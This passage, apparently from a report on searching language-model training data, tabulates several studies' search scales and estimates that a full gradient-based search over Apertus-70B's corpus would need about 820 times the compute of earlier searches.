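| Matlin and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | 10.5 billion tokens | 0.45% of documents |
| Choe and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 billion tokens | Less than 0.01% |
| Li and colleagues | Apertus-70B | Up to 1.95 billion tokens | None; all the fine-tuning examples, shortened to 512 tokens |

Every complete search in the table used a model with at most 8 billion parameters and a corpus of at most 160 billion tokens. Compared with those maximums, the Apertus model has almost nine times as many parameters and its corpus has 94 times as many tokens, so a full gradient pass would take about 820 times as much compute.

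Even full-text search has not yet covered all of the Apertus training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes an index, built on the same supercomputer, that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens, or 57 per cent.
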